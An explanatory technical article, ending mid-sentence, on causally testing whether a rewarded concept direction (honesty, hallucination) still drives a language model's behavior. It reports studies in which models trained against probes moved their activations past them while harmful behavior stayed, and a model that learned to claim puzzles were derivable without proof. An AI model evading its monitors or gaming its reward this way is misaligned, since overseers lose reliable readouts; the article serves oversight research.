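# Causal tests of whether a rewarded concept direction still drives a model's behavior

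## Why an accurate readout is not enough after training

Some training rewards a language model using a score computed from the model's own internals, such as a score for honesty or factual correctness. After such training, the score can still track honesty even though the model's answers no longer depend on it. Checking the score's accuracy does not reveal this. Detecting it requires a causal test of the rewarded concept direction, in which the experimenter changes the score inside the running model, leaves the rest as it was, and observes whether the answers change.

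### Activations, directions and probes

The models in question are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, usually thousands of them, and that vector is the activation. The layers share a running vector, the residual stream, which each of them reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as

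$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$. The attention term adds information from other token positions, which gives $h'_\ell$. The MLP, a small network that acts on each position separately, then computes its own term from $h'_\ell$. Because layers mostly add to the stream, something that layer 5 wrote can still be there at layer 30 even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a small study of one model, a conversation partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8 but had no causal effect there.

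Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. To find the direction for honesty, for example, researchers collect honest and dishonest answers, record the activation at layer 20 for each, subtract the dishonest average from the honest average, and rescale the difference to get a unit vector $v$, the honesty direction. The readout for an activation $h$ is the projection $r = v \cdot h$. Suppose the researchers center the readout so that honest answers average $+1$ and dishonest ones $-1$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

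Researchers can also get a direction by training a linear probe, a small classifier that computes $g(w \cdot h + b)$, where $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. They fit $w$ and $b$ to activations with known labels, then use the weight vector $w$ as $v$.

The usual measure of a readout is AUROC, the probability that a random honest answer scores higher than a random dishonest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. If the readouts in the example are normally distributed, the difference between a random honest score and a random dishonest score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is about 0.92. Classifying answers as honest when they score above zero, and dishonest otherwise, would be right about 84% of the time. Unlike AUROC, this accuracy depends on the cutoff, a difference that becomes important after training.

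### How a readout becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is usually a person, a test suite or another model, but it can also be the readout. If two answers to a question have readouts of $r = 1.4$ and $r = -0.6$, the update favors the first without anyone checking which answer was honest.

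One design choice governs most of what follows: which network computes the activation. Write $\theta$ for the weights in training and $\phi$ for the weights of the network that does the reading. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of such an objective into two parts. In the honesty example, with a reward to increase, their formula becomes

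$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer}) \,\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta\, r \,\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(\text{answer})$ is the probability that the model produces the answer. The first term changes which answers come out. The second changes the score of an answer whose text stays the same: it can lift a lie from $-0.6$ to $1.4$ without altering a word of it. This second term exists only when the model in training reads itself ($\phi = \theta$) and the training code lets the gradient pass through the readout.

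Blocking the gradient removes the second term, but the readout for a given text still changes during training because updates to the model's weights change its activations. The stricter option is to take the readout from a frozen copy of the original model. Each text then has the same score throughout training, so the model can increase its reward only by writing something different.

### A real case: *Features as Rewards*

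In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that works on model internals, set out to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, fact-heavy answers. Checking such answers properly is expensive, so they trained four probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro had assigned using web search.

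Two of the probes form a monitor. One finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim (AUROC 0.88), and the other estimates whether a claim is a hallucination (0.94). When the monitor flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. The other two probes (0.88 each) grade retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies their scores by Gemma's own text-based ratings of whether the reply is legible and on topic. Training ran for 360 steps. The four probes are a little more complicated than the honesty example because they use attention to weigh activations across many tokens, so none of them reduces to a single direction that an experimenter could intervene on.

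Prasad and colleagues' main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations for the whole system, which combines the trained model, a monitor, corrections inserted into the text as it is written, and selection of the best of 32 candidate corrections. They attribute about 10 points of the fall to the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, 35 to the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows them, and 13 to the corrections themselves. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitor and inserted corrections, already achieves a fall of about 31%. A causal test would concern the change in what the model does by itself, which is much smaller than 58%.

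Throughout training, the reward probes scored the frozen base model's activations as it processed corrections written by the model being trained. No gradient could reach the trained model through the probes. Prasad and colleagues chose this setup to keep the model from learning to evade the probes, but they acknowledge that heavier optimization might still defeat it.

### Reading the reward from the model in training

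Other groups have let the gradient through. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a case close to the running example: probes for dishonesty on the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, with the probe scores as a loss that the model reduces directly. When the researchers refitted the probes after every update, the model contradicted its own stated beliefs less often under pressure. In the matching experiments on harmful requests, a probe with fixed weights did badly. The activations crossed to the safe side of its boundary and much of the harmful behavior remained. (A fixed probe on a changing model is a different thing from a frozen copy of the model. In the first case the activations can move under the probe, in the second they cannot.)

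Fel and colleagues compared the arrangements on harmfulness, using Mistral-7B and a Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe supplied only a reward, with no gradient through it, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, and a reward read from a frozen copy did about as well. An arithmetic game with a forbidden answer file showed a similar difference. The harmfulness runs used one seed per setting, but the gap is large and consistent with the formula, since it appears where the second term is present.

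A frozen copy doesn't guarantee good behavior either. In longer runs, Fel and colleagues saw answers turn into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen reader scored as harmless. A frozen copy also doesn't keep the model's representation from changing, and a probe's score can hold steady even when that change is considerable. Under the frozen-copy reward on Mistral, the difference between average harmful and average safe activations rotated by about 50 degrees while the original probe's score stayed at 0.84.

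### What the Goodfire team measured afterwards

Prasad and colleagues ran two checks on their probes after training. They first applied the monitor, which had played no part in the reward, to the trained model's activations. With inserted corrections, it reached a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, meaning that 85% of the claims it flagted were hallucinations and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. The main text doesn't report the monitor's precision or recall on the untrained model, so these figures show that the monitor worked after training, but not whether training had made it less accurate.

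In the second check, the trained model wrote 32 candidate corrections for each hallucination, and the reward probes selected one, once using the base model's activations and once using the trained model's. Essentially the same share of hallucinations was properly corrected or retracted either way. This is decent evidence that training preserved the probes' ranking, but it comes from a single seed, and selecting one candidate from 32 mostly tests the top of the ranking.

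Both checks measure prediction. The main text reports no experiment that removes, replaces or adds to a probe's component in the trained model to see whether its factual behavior changes, and the paper doesn't claim to show a causal link. Its background section separates readouts that merely predict a concept from those where an intervention changes behavior, and a reward needs only the first kind. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the blog version, gives a reason to expect weak causal links even before training: the machinery that checks a fact may not be well "wired up" to the machinery that states it. If so, finding no dependence in the trained model would not show that training removed it, because it may never have existed. Showing a loss requires running the same test on the model before training.

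### Three questions about a rewarded direction

For the honesty direction after training, there are three things to find out.

1. Does the readout still predict the concept? Researchers collect fresh honest and dishonest answers and compute the AUROC.
2. Does behavior still depend on the direction? They take a running model, move $r$ from $-1$ to $+1$ with everything else in the activation unchanged, and see whether it answers differently.
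3. Does that dependence have the form the concept predicts? Raising $r$ should make answers more honest and lowering it less so, on questions where the model might lie, and a recipe for soup should come out much the same.

The third is easy to forget. Suppose that raising $r$ makes the model refuse nearly everything. Measured lying then falls, because a refusal is not a lie. The model's behavior does depend on the direction, but the direction controls refusal rather than lying.

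The gap between the first two questions is an old problem in the study of probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account of it. Researchers train a probe on the activations of an already trained model, and the model's original task plays no part in training the probe. A high score therefore shows that a probe can extract a property from the activations, but not whether the model uses that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) makes the same point about a truthfulness probe on a current model.

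A small calculation shows how complete the gap can be. Suppose the layers above layer 20 decide whether to tell the truth from a score

$$s = a\,r + c\,q$$

where $r$ is the honesty readout and $q$ is the readout along some perpendicular direction, perhaps one that tracks how much an answer resembles those that graders liked. Before training $a = 1$ and $c = 0$. Training changes only the upper layers and leaves $a = 0$ and $c = 1$. The activations at layer 20 for any given text are exactly what they were, so on the same test texts the AUROC is still 0.92, to every decimal place. Yet moving $r$ now does nothing. If $q$ happens to go along with honesty on the test questions, the model's answers look fine as well, and the trouble starts only on questions where the two come apart.

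Better probing practice does not show whether the model uses the property that the probe reads. Belinkov describes control tasks, in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract its score on those from its score on the real ones. This guards against probes that simply memorize. It gives better evidence that the activations encode the property, but the test still does not involve the model's upper layers. Interventions do involve them, and the early results that Belinkov reviews were mixed. In one study, using a probe for grammatical number to adjust activations improved a language model's handling of subject–verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could easily read did not always hurt the model's predictions much.

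### What is at stake in practice

A reward computed from a frozen copy has to be accurate, but it can work even if the trained model doesn't use the direction. Whether the model uses it matters when developers keep relying on the direction after training. They might use the honesty readout to detect lies, assuming the model has to use the direction to lie, or they might plan to steer along the direction to correct misbehavior. If $a = 0$, detection relies only on a correlation that held on the test set, and steering has no effect. The AUROC would be 0.92 whether or not $a$ is zero, and a refitted probe or a best-of-32 comparison could look equally good in both cases.

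*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a case in which a probe still scored well after the model's behavior had gone bad, though no probe was part of the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which a goal either follows from given rules or doesn't. The reward gave credit for the verdict "derivable" even without a proof, and in ten runs the model came to give that verdict on most or all of the puzzles where it was false. A linear probe they had fitted before training still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cutoff, however, the probe classified 55 to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, because the scores had shifted upward together with little change in their ranking.

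In this case, at least, a check with the old cutoff would have flagged a problem, but it would not have shown whether the direction still had its causal role. The later layers may still have used the direction as before, so that when training pushed the underivable puzzles across the cutoff, the direction drove the false verdicts. Or the later layers may have come to determine the verdict some other way, and the shift in the readout was a by-product. Bottman and Oblomkov report no intervention on the direction, and their probe scores are consistent with both explanations. One could test between them by moving an underivable puzzle's readout back to where it was before training. The model should return to the right verdict if the direction was driving the false one, and keep bluffing if the shift was a by-product.

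## How ablation, patching and steering test a direction

Restoring a puzzle's readout to its value before training is one example of an intervention on a direction. The three standard methods are to remove the activation's component along the direction (ablation), replace it with its value on another input (patching), or add to it (steering). The layers after the edit then run as usual, and the experimenter records the model's answer.

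### The three operations

To ablate a direction, researchers run the model on a prompt, stop at a chosen layer and token position, compute the projection $v^\top h$ (the same number as $v \cdot h$), and subtract that much of $v$:

$$h' = h - v\,(v^\top h)$$

Since $v$ has length 1, the new projection is exactly zero, and everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was. A common variant sets the projection to its average $m$ over some set of ordinary inputs:

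$$h' = h - v\,(v^\top h - m)$$

Either way, every input now has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use that component to distinguish honest cases from dishonest ones. If the answers change, they depended on the component, so ablation tests whether the component is necessary.

Patching takes two inputs, for instance a prompt on which the model answers honestly and a matching one on which it lies. The researchers run the honest prompt and store its projection. They then run the other prompt and swap the stored value in:

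$$h' = h + v\,(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h)$$

In patching, the size of the edit is the natural difference between the two inputs, so the test measures the effect of differences of that size.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the logic with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose some location inside it holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the experimenter replaces that location's contents with what it held on (4, 5, 6), the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use the location, the output stays at 6, even if a probe can read the sum there.

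Geiger and colleagues exchanged whole representations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, exchanged only the value along a single direction, between positive and negative movie reviews. In Pythia-1.4b, this flipped the verdict in 53.5% of cases with a direction optimized for patching, 17.4% with the difference between the positive and negative averages, and 0.6% with a random direction. The direction that separates two classes is therefore not always the one with the most influence. Researchers studying sentiment can search for a better direction, but those studying a rewarded direction have to test the one that was rewarded.

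Steering needs no second input:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In steering, the experimenter adds the direction to the model's activations, scaled by a positive or negative coefficient $\alpha$, and checks whether this is enough to produce the behavior. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses addition to test sufficiency and ablation as complementary evidence of necessity.

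### Why the three can disagree

Suppose the model in the earlier example answers honestly when its score, $s = a\,r + c\,q$, is above zero. Suppose also that $a = c = 1$ and that $q$ carries honesty as well as $r$ does, with independent noise. On prompts that invite a lie, $r$ and $q$ both average $-1$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers honestly about 8% of the time. Setting $r$ to its overall mean of zero raises that to only 16%, because $q$ still averages $-1$. Patching in values of $r$ from honest inputs raises it to 50%. The same direction therefore has an effect of 8 percentage points by ablation and 42 by patching. Both numbers are correct, but ablation gives a small effect whenever the model has a second copy of the information.

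Ablation can also change a behavior when steering does not. Suppose a model admits a mistake only if $r$ is high and the user has asked about it. Ablation then stops the admissions, but steering has no effect on prompts where the user hasn't asked.

Another reason is that ablation to the mean and patching keep the projection within or near its natural range, whereas steering can push it anywhere. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave Qwen and Llama models ten examples of a word task (present to past tense for Qwen, English to Spanish for Llama) with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. For comparison, they patched in the activations from a correctly ordered prompt, at the final token and at every layer from the chosen one upward. This restored the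 right answer on all 64 test prompts.

Doing the same at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of that gain, as did adding a standard steering vector for the task, scaled to the size of the natural difference. At its usual strength, the same vector gave 54% of the gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was then 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues had picked both settings because steering worked well there, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is. The task information may also be spread over several layers. Still, successful steering by itself is weak evidence about normal operation, because a large enough push may act through a dormant pathway, one that normal inputs leave inactive.

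### Layer, position, baseline and dose

A paper that reports having "ablated the direction" has made at least four choices that can change the answer.

One choice is which layers to edit. If researchers edit only layer 20, later layers can recompute the component from what remains and write it back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it at all 80 layers. The unwanted behavior fell from 21 to 9 of 50 completions in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. However, $v$ may not represent the same thing at layer 5 as at layer 40, so removing it everywhere may also remove something unrelated. For a rewarded direction, it seems sensible to run both single-layer and all-layer edits. Editing the layer that supplied the reward tests the component the reward scored, and removing the direction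 at every layer tests whether any layer uses it.

The best layer for steering also varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the most effective layer for seven behaviors in four models. It was a third to halfway up in two Llama models and Mistral, but about two thirds up in Qwen2.5. A null result at a single layer, chosen because another study used it, is therefore weak evidence that the direction has no effect on behavior.

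Token position matters because attention copies information forward. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the sentiment direction at every position reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on movie reviews by 76%, and that removing it at commas alone reduced it by 36%. The model had gathered each clause's sentiment at the comma, so an experimenter who edited only the adjectives would have missed those copies. But editing more positions isn't always better. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered models toward correct arithmetic at one step, at every step, and at further positions. Steering more often changed more outcomes, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

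Ablation can set the projection onto a direction to zero or to its mean. The running example hides the difference because the researchers centered the readout, which puts the mean at zero. Suppose the raw projections are about 31 for honest answers and 29 for dishonest ones. Mean ablation sets them all to 30. Zero ablation lowers them all by about 30, though honest and dishonest answers differ by only 2, and the model may break for reasons unrelated to honesty. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, attribute erratic ablation results at the last layer to this problem. Activations there cluster far from zero, so zeroing a direction that overlaps with their shared component disturbs the model on ordinary text too. The mean is the safer default, and the report of the experiment should state which inputs were averaged.

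The last choice is the dose, $\alpha / \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $v^\top h$ over natural inputs. A raw $\alpha$ of 8 is meaningless without knowing how much the projection naturally varies. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers, the example has $\sigma = \sqrt{2}$, so moving the average dishonest answer to the honest average takes a dose of 1.4. Doses up to about 2 stay within the model's normal operating range.

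Many papers scale the added vector differently. Raj divides its length by the typical length of the whole activation, which helps compare layers but can make a large push look small. If activations in the example have length 100, a push of 0.2 on Raj's scale is 20 units, or 14 standard deviations along $v$.

### Saying in advance what the concept predicts

With so many settings to choose from, some combination will usually produce some change. Researchers can guard against being misled by this by writing down, before the test, which behaviors they expect to change and which they don't, the direction of each change, and how the effect will grow with the strength of the intervention.

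The sign of a direction is the easiest part to check, since pushing up and pushing down should have opposite effects. *What's in a Name?* (2026) found roughly this symmetry for a direction that makes models guess a drug's properties from its name. Raj steered toward and away from hallucination, which worked as intended on multiple-choice questions but failed on free-form answers with the same settings. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model rated hallucination in the free-form answers at 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Testing only the push toward hallucination would have made the steering look successful.

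Predicting what steering should leave unchanged takes more thought than predicting what it should change. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to keep models factual when a user is wrong. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user asserts something false and one where the user is right. A direction for truth should raise the score on the first prompt without lowering it on the second. Steering raised the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect from a direction for disagreeing with people.

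Shih and colleagues tested a more exact prediction in another experiment. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, changed the state it had stored internally, and asked it for the next state. If the model uses the stored state, its answer must be the result of applying the next move to the edited state, and must change when the move changes. The model's answers fit this prediction in 80 to 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Honesty has no such update rule, but a good prediction about an honesty direction is likewise one that a generic disturbance would be unlikely to fulfil.

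In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how word probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified model. As strength increases, the total probability of words belonging to the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words rises and then falls. The outcome measure should therefore cover the concept rather than one word.

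Measured steering effects can also fall as the dose increases. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), steering raised the share of answers that followed the supplied context from 47% to 58% at $\alpha = 30$, but only to 56% at 40. The highest dose that passed every check for side effects was 20. Averages can also hide inputs that move the wrong way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of such inputs alongside the slope of the curve.

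### Control directions

Any large enough intervention changes a model's output, so researchers repeat the intervention along control directions, usually random ones at the same strength. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction moved the outcome by 6.6 points compared with no steering. At that strength, the probe's direction still moved the outcome 24 points further upward and 18 points further downward than the random one, so the finding held up. Comparing only with the unsteered model would have mixed the effect of the probe's direction with the effect of steering in any direction.

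Directions of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts, because it may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted every direction until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated text by the same amount. After this matching, random directions still produced, on average, 26.5% of the real direction's effect. Raj applied a similar match and found that the controls had almost no effect, while the real directions produced an average gain of 12 points. The effect of a random direction evidently depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it in each experiment.

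A stricter control rebuilds the direction from the same data after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. The result is meant to share everything with the real direction except the concept. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one (a cosine of 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Four of 320 outperformed the real direction, but all four had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were not independent of it. Reporting each control's cosine with the real direction is easy and keeps readers from mistaking near-copies for independent directions.

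Random directions are a fairly weak control for ablation. In a 4,000-dimensional space, a random direction holds on average 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it removes very little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did check that its random ablation had some effect. The wording changed in 42 and 44 of 50 completions, while the behavior stayed at its usual rate. A fairer control would be a direction along which activations naturally vary as much as they do along $v$.

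### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can check whether an intervention changed the activation as intended before examining its effect on behavior. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) assess this by completeness, which is how thoroughly the edit changed the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changed other properties. They measure both with validation probes, which are trained on separate data from the probes that guided the edit.

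Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's prediction after the edit, and $P^*$ what it ought to predict. The distance $\delta$ between them is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no property is just the difference in the probability of "yes". When the edit is supposed to install a particular value, as patching does, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

When it is supposed to remove the property, the target is an even spread over the $k$ possible values, and a factor keeps the scale between 0 and 1:

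$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

Selectivity compares the probe's predictions for some other property before and after the edit, divided by the largest shift $M$ that was possible:

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{M}$$

Suppose a validation probe still gives an honest answer an 80% chance of being honest after the honesty direction is ablated. The target was 50%, so $\delta = 0.3$ and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. Suppose also the output of a politeness probe drops from 90% to 70%. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.9 = 0.78$.

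Canby and colleagues tested six methods on grammatical number in BERT, an older language model from Google. At the last layer, two methods for removing the property had completeness scores of only 0.33 and 0.30. A linear method that installed the opposite value scored 1.00, with nearly the same selectivity (0.72 against 0.78). Canby and colleagues suspect that removal is partly ill-defined as a goal, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so a validation probe is never trained on such an activation. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B.

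If ablating a rewarded direction $v$ has no effect on behavior and completeness is only 0.4, the behavior doesn't require the component along $v$, but the model may still be using honesty information elsewhere in the activation. The null result is therefore evidence against the direction, which a monitor or steering method relies on, but it is little evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

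### A full ablation test: the capitulation study

Models often give in when a user objects to a correct answer. Aamir and Bin Adil, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), tested whether a single direction drives this in eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of these models had been trained on the direction. The study is useful here because it goes through the whole procedure, with the criteria fixed before data collection.

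The models answered 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user pushed back in one of four ways, such as plain doubt or an appeal to an expert, with five wordings for each. A judge model graded the second reply. A *flip* means the model first answered correctly and then committed to a wrong answer. Replies that committed to no answer went into a separate category.

To find the direction, Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions on which the model flipped under some objections and held firm under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for holding firm from the average for flipping, then averaged these differences over all the questions. Without this within-question comparison, the direction might have separated hard questions from easy ones.

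The direction then had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 on questions left out of the fit and beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. All five models below 7 billion parameters failed this test, and the three larger ones passed. A positive control applied the same procedure to an easier distinction, whether the conversation contained any objection at all. Its AUROC was 1.000 in every model, so the failures weren't due to a broken pipeline. This control checks only the fitting of directions and doesn't establish that ablation would reveal a causal role if there were one.

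The causal test removed a direction at every layer and compared flip rates on held-out questions with and without the ablation, using only questions that the model initially got right in both conditions. The test covered one direction that had passed comfortably, one that had barely passed, and one that had failed.

| Model | AUROC at the gate | Flip rate before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
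|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (pass) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. Non-committal replies stayed at about 2%, so the model didn't merely become evasive. The other two models showed no clear effect, even though the Qwen2.5-1.5B direction also beat its shuffled labels. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality, rather than statistical significance, predicts whether the direction matters causally.

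That conclusion is stronger than the three rows support. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Estimating from the intervals, I find that the two Qwen results differ by about one standard error. The Llama result is a clearer null, about two and a half standard errors from the Qwen2.5-7B result, but it comes from another model family. The ablation software also produced repetitive text in 13% of cases on Llama, whether or not the edit was applied. So the evidence for a causal role in Qwen2.5-7B is decent, but the link to AUROC is supported mostly by one comparison across families.

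The negative control is also weak because the failed direction came from a smaller model, so both the direction and the model differ from the successful case. Ablating control directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself would have tested more directly whether ablating any direction makes that model capitulate less. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that steering would have helped too. If removing the direction reduces capitulation, adding it should increase capitulation.

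### Testing before and after training

To detect the loss of a causal role, researchers run the test on two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from before training and one from after. Write $E$ for the change in behavior when they intervene along $v$, and $C$ for the average change along the control directions. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (E_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}) - (E_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

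Say that ablation lowers the rate of honest answers by 12 points before training and 3 points after, and that control ablations lower it by 1 point each time. The effect net of controls has gone from −11 to −2, and $\Delta$ is 9 points. This number needs its own confidence interval. A clear effect before training and an unclear one after don't establish a loss, for the same reason that the two Qwen models above don't establish a difference. (The interval for $\Delta$ is also wider than the one for either test, which raises the number of prompts required.)

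Everything except the weights has to stay the same, including prompts, doses, controls, grading and even numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that lowering the precision changed the label of about one episode in ten, which is more than many of the effects under study.

A direction can seem to have lost influence when its causal role hasn't changed, if training has changed how often the model is honest. Suppose the intervention lowers the log-odds of an honest answer by 1 both before and after training. If the model was honest 80% of the time before training, the intervention lowers that to about 60%, a drop of about 20 points. If training raised the rate to 98%, the same intervention lowers it to about 95%, a drop of about 3 points. The later layers depend on the direction exactly as before, but the effect in percentage points is only about a sixth as large. Measuring the effect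 in log-odds avoids this problem, as does choosing prompts on which both checkpoints are honest about half the time.

Steering strength can also mislead in the opposite way, because a large push can hide a drop in the direction's effect. Suppose the score $s$ is the log-odds of an honest answer and starts at $-1$ in both checkpoints, and training has halved the weight $a$ from 1 to 0.5. A push of $\alpha = 2$ raises the honesty rate by 46 points before training and 23 after, which reveals the drop. A push of $\alpha = 20$ raises it by 73 points both times, because it brings the rate to nearly 100% at either weight.

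Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, ran into this problem when comparing ordinary chat with work as an agent with tools, rather than comparing two checkpoints. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. In one model it fell from 3.9 to 0.6. A comparison at a single dose could therefore have shown a larger effect in either setting, depending on the dose chosen. Pinto recommends sweeping the dose in both settings and comparing the curves, including the dose at which each reaches half its full effect. For a rewarded direction, the low end of the curve matters most because the model operates there when nobody intervenes.

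The direction may also have moved, as the one between harmful and safe activations did in Fel and colleagues' frozen-copy run. The researchers should therefore test the original $v$ on both checkpoints with the same $\alpha$, and also fit a new direction to the trained model. If $v$ has lost its effect and the new direction has a strong one, the model still uses the concept, but a monitor or steering method built on $v$ no longer targets the direction the model uses.

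Finally, a direction may lose influence during training for reasons other than the reward. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) repeated one steering evaluation on successive checkpoints from the ordinary chat post-training of OLMo-3, an openly released model. The steering score fell from 1.8 after the first stage to 0.6 and then 0.3. All three scores are small, but the trend suggests that a direction can lose influence without being rewarded. To attribute a loss to the reward, researchers also need to run the same test on a third checkpoint that had the same amount of training on similar prompts, but with a reward from another source.

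## Accurate readouts of information the model does not use

A before-and-after comparison can show that a direction lost its causal role only if the direction had one before training, and many directions do not. In models not trained on a readout, researchers have found accurate readouts that have little or no effect on behavior, and others whose effect differs from what the concept predicts.

### A network small enough to check by hand

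Geiger and colleagues also give a version of their adding network in which every weight is known. It adds $i$, $j$ and $k$ using three hidden units:

$$u_1 = i + j \qquad u_2 = i + j + k \qquad u_3 = k$$

The output is $0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the network outputs 6.

A probe on $u_1$ recovers $i + j$ on every input, and a probe on $u_3$ recovers $k$. But if the experimenter overwrites $u_1$ with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the output is still 6. Overwriting $u_2$ with 15, its value on the same input, changes the output to 15. Someone who saw only the probe results and the correct outputs might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

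The weight from $u_1$ to the output is zero, just as $a = 0$ in the honesty example, but here training did not remove the connection.

### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early systematic test on a language model, asking whether BERT uses six grammatical properties to predict words. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

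| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Named-entity type | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The probe could detect where a phrase starts, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. However, six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, and the damage isn't strictly comparable between properties because the removals differ greatly in size.

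The result also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. Similarly, a null result for a rewarded direction applies only to the kind of prompt the researchers tested.

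### A truth probe, feature by feature

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the direction found by a truth probe drives the behavior of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They split this direction up using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long fixed list:

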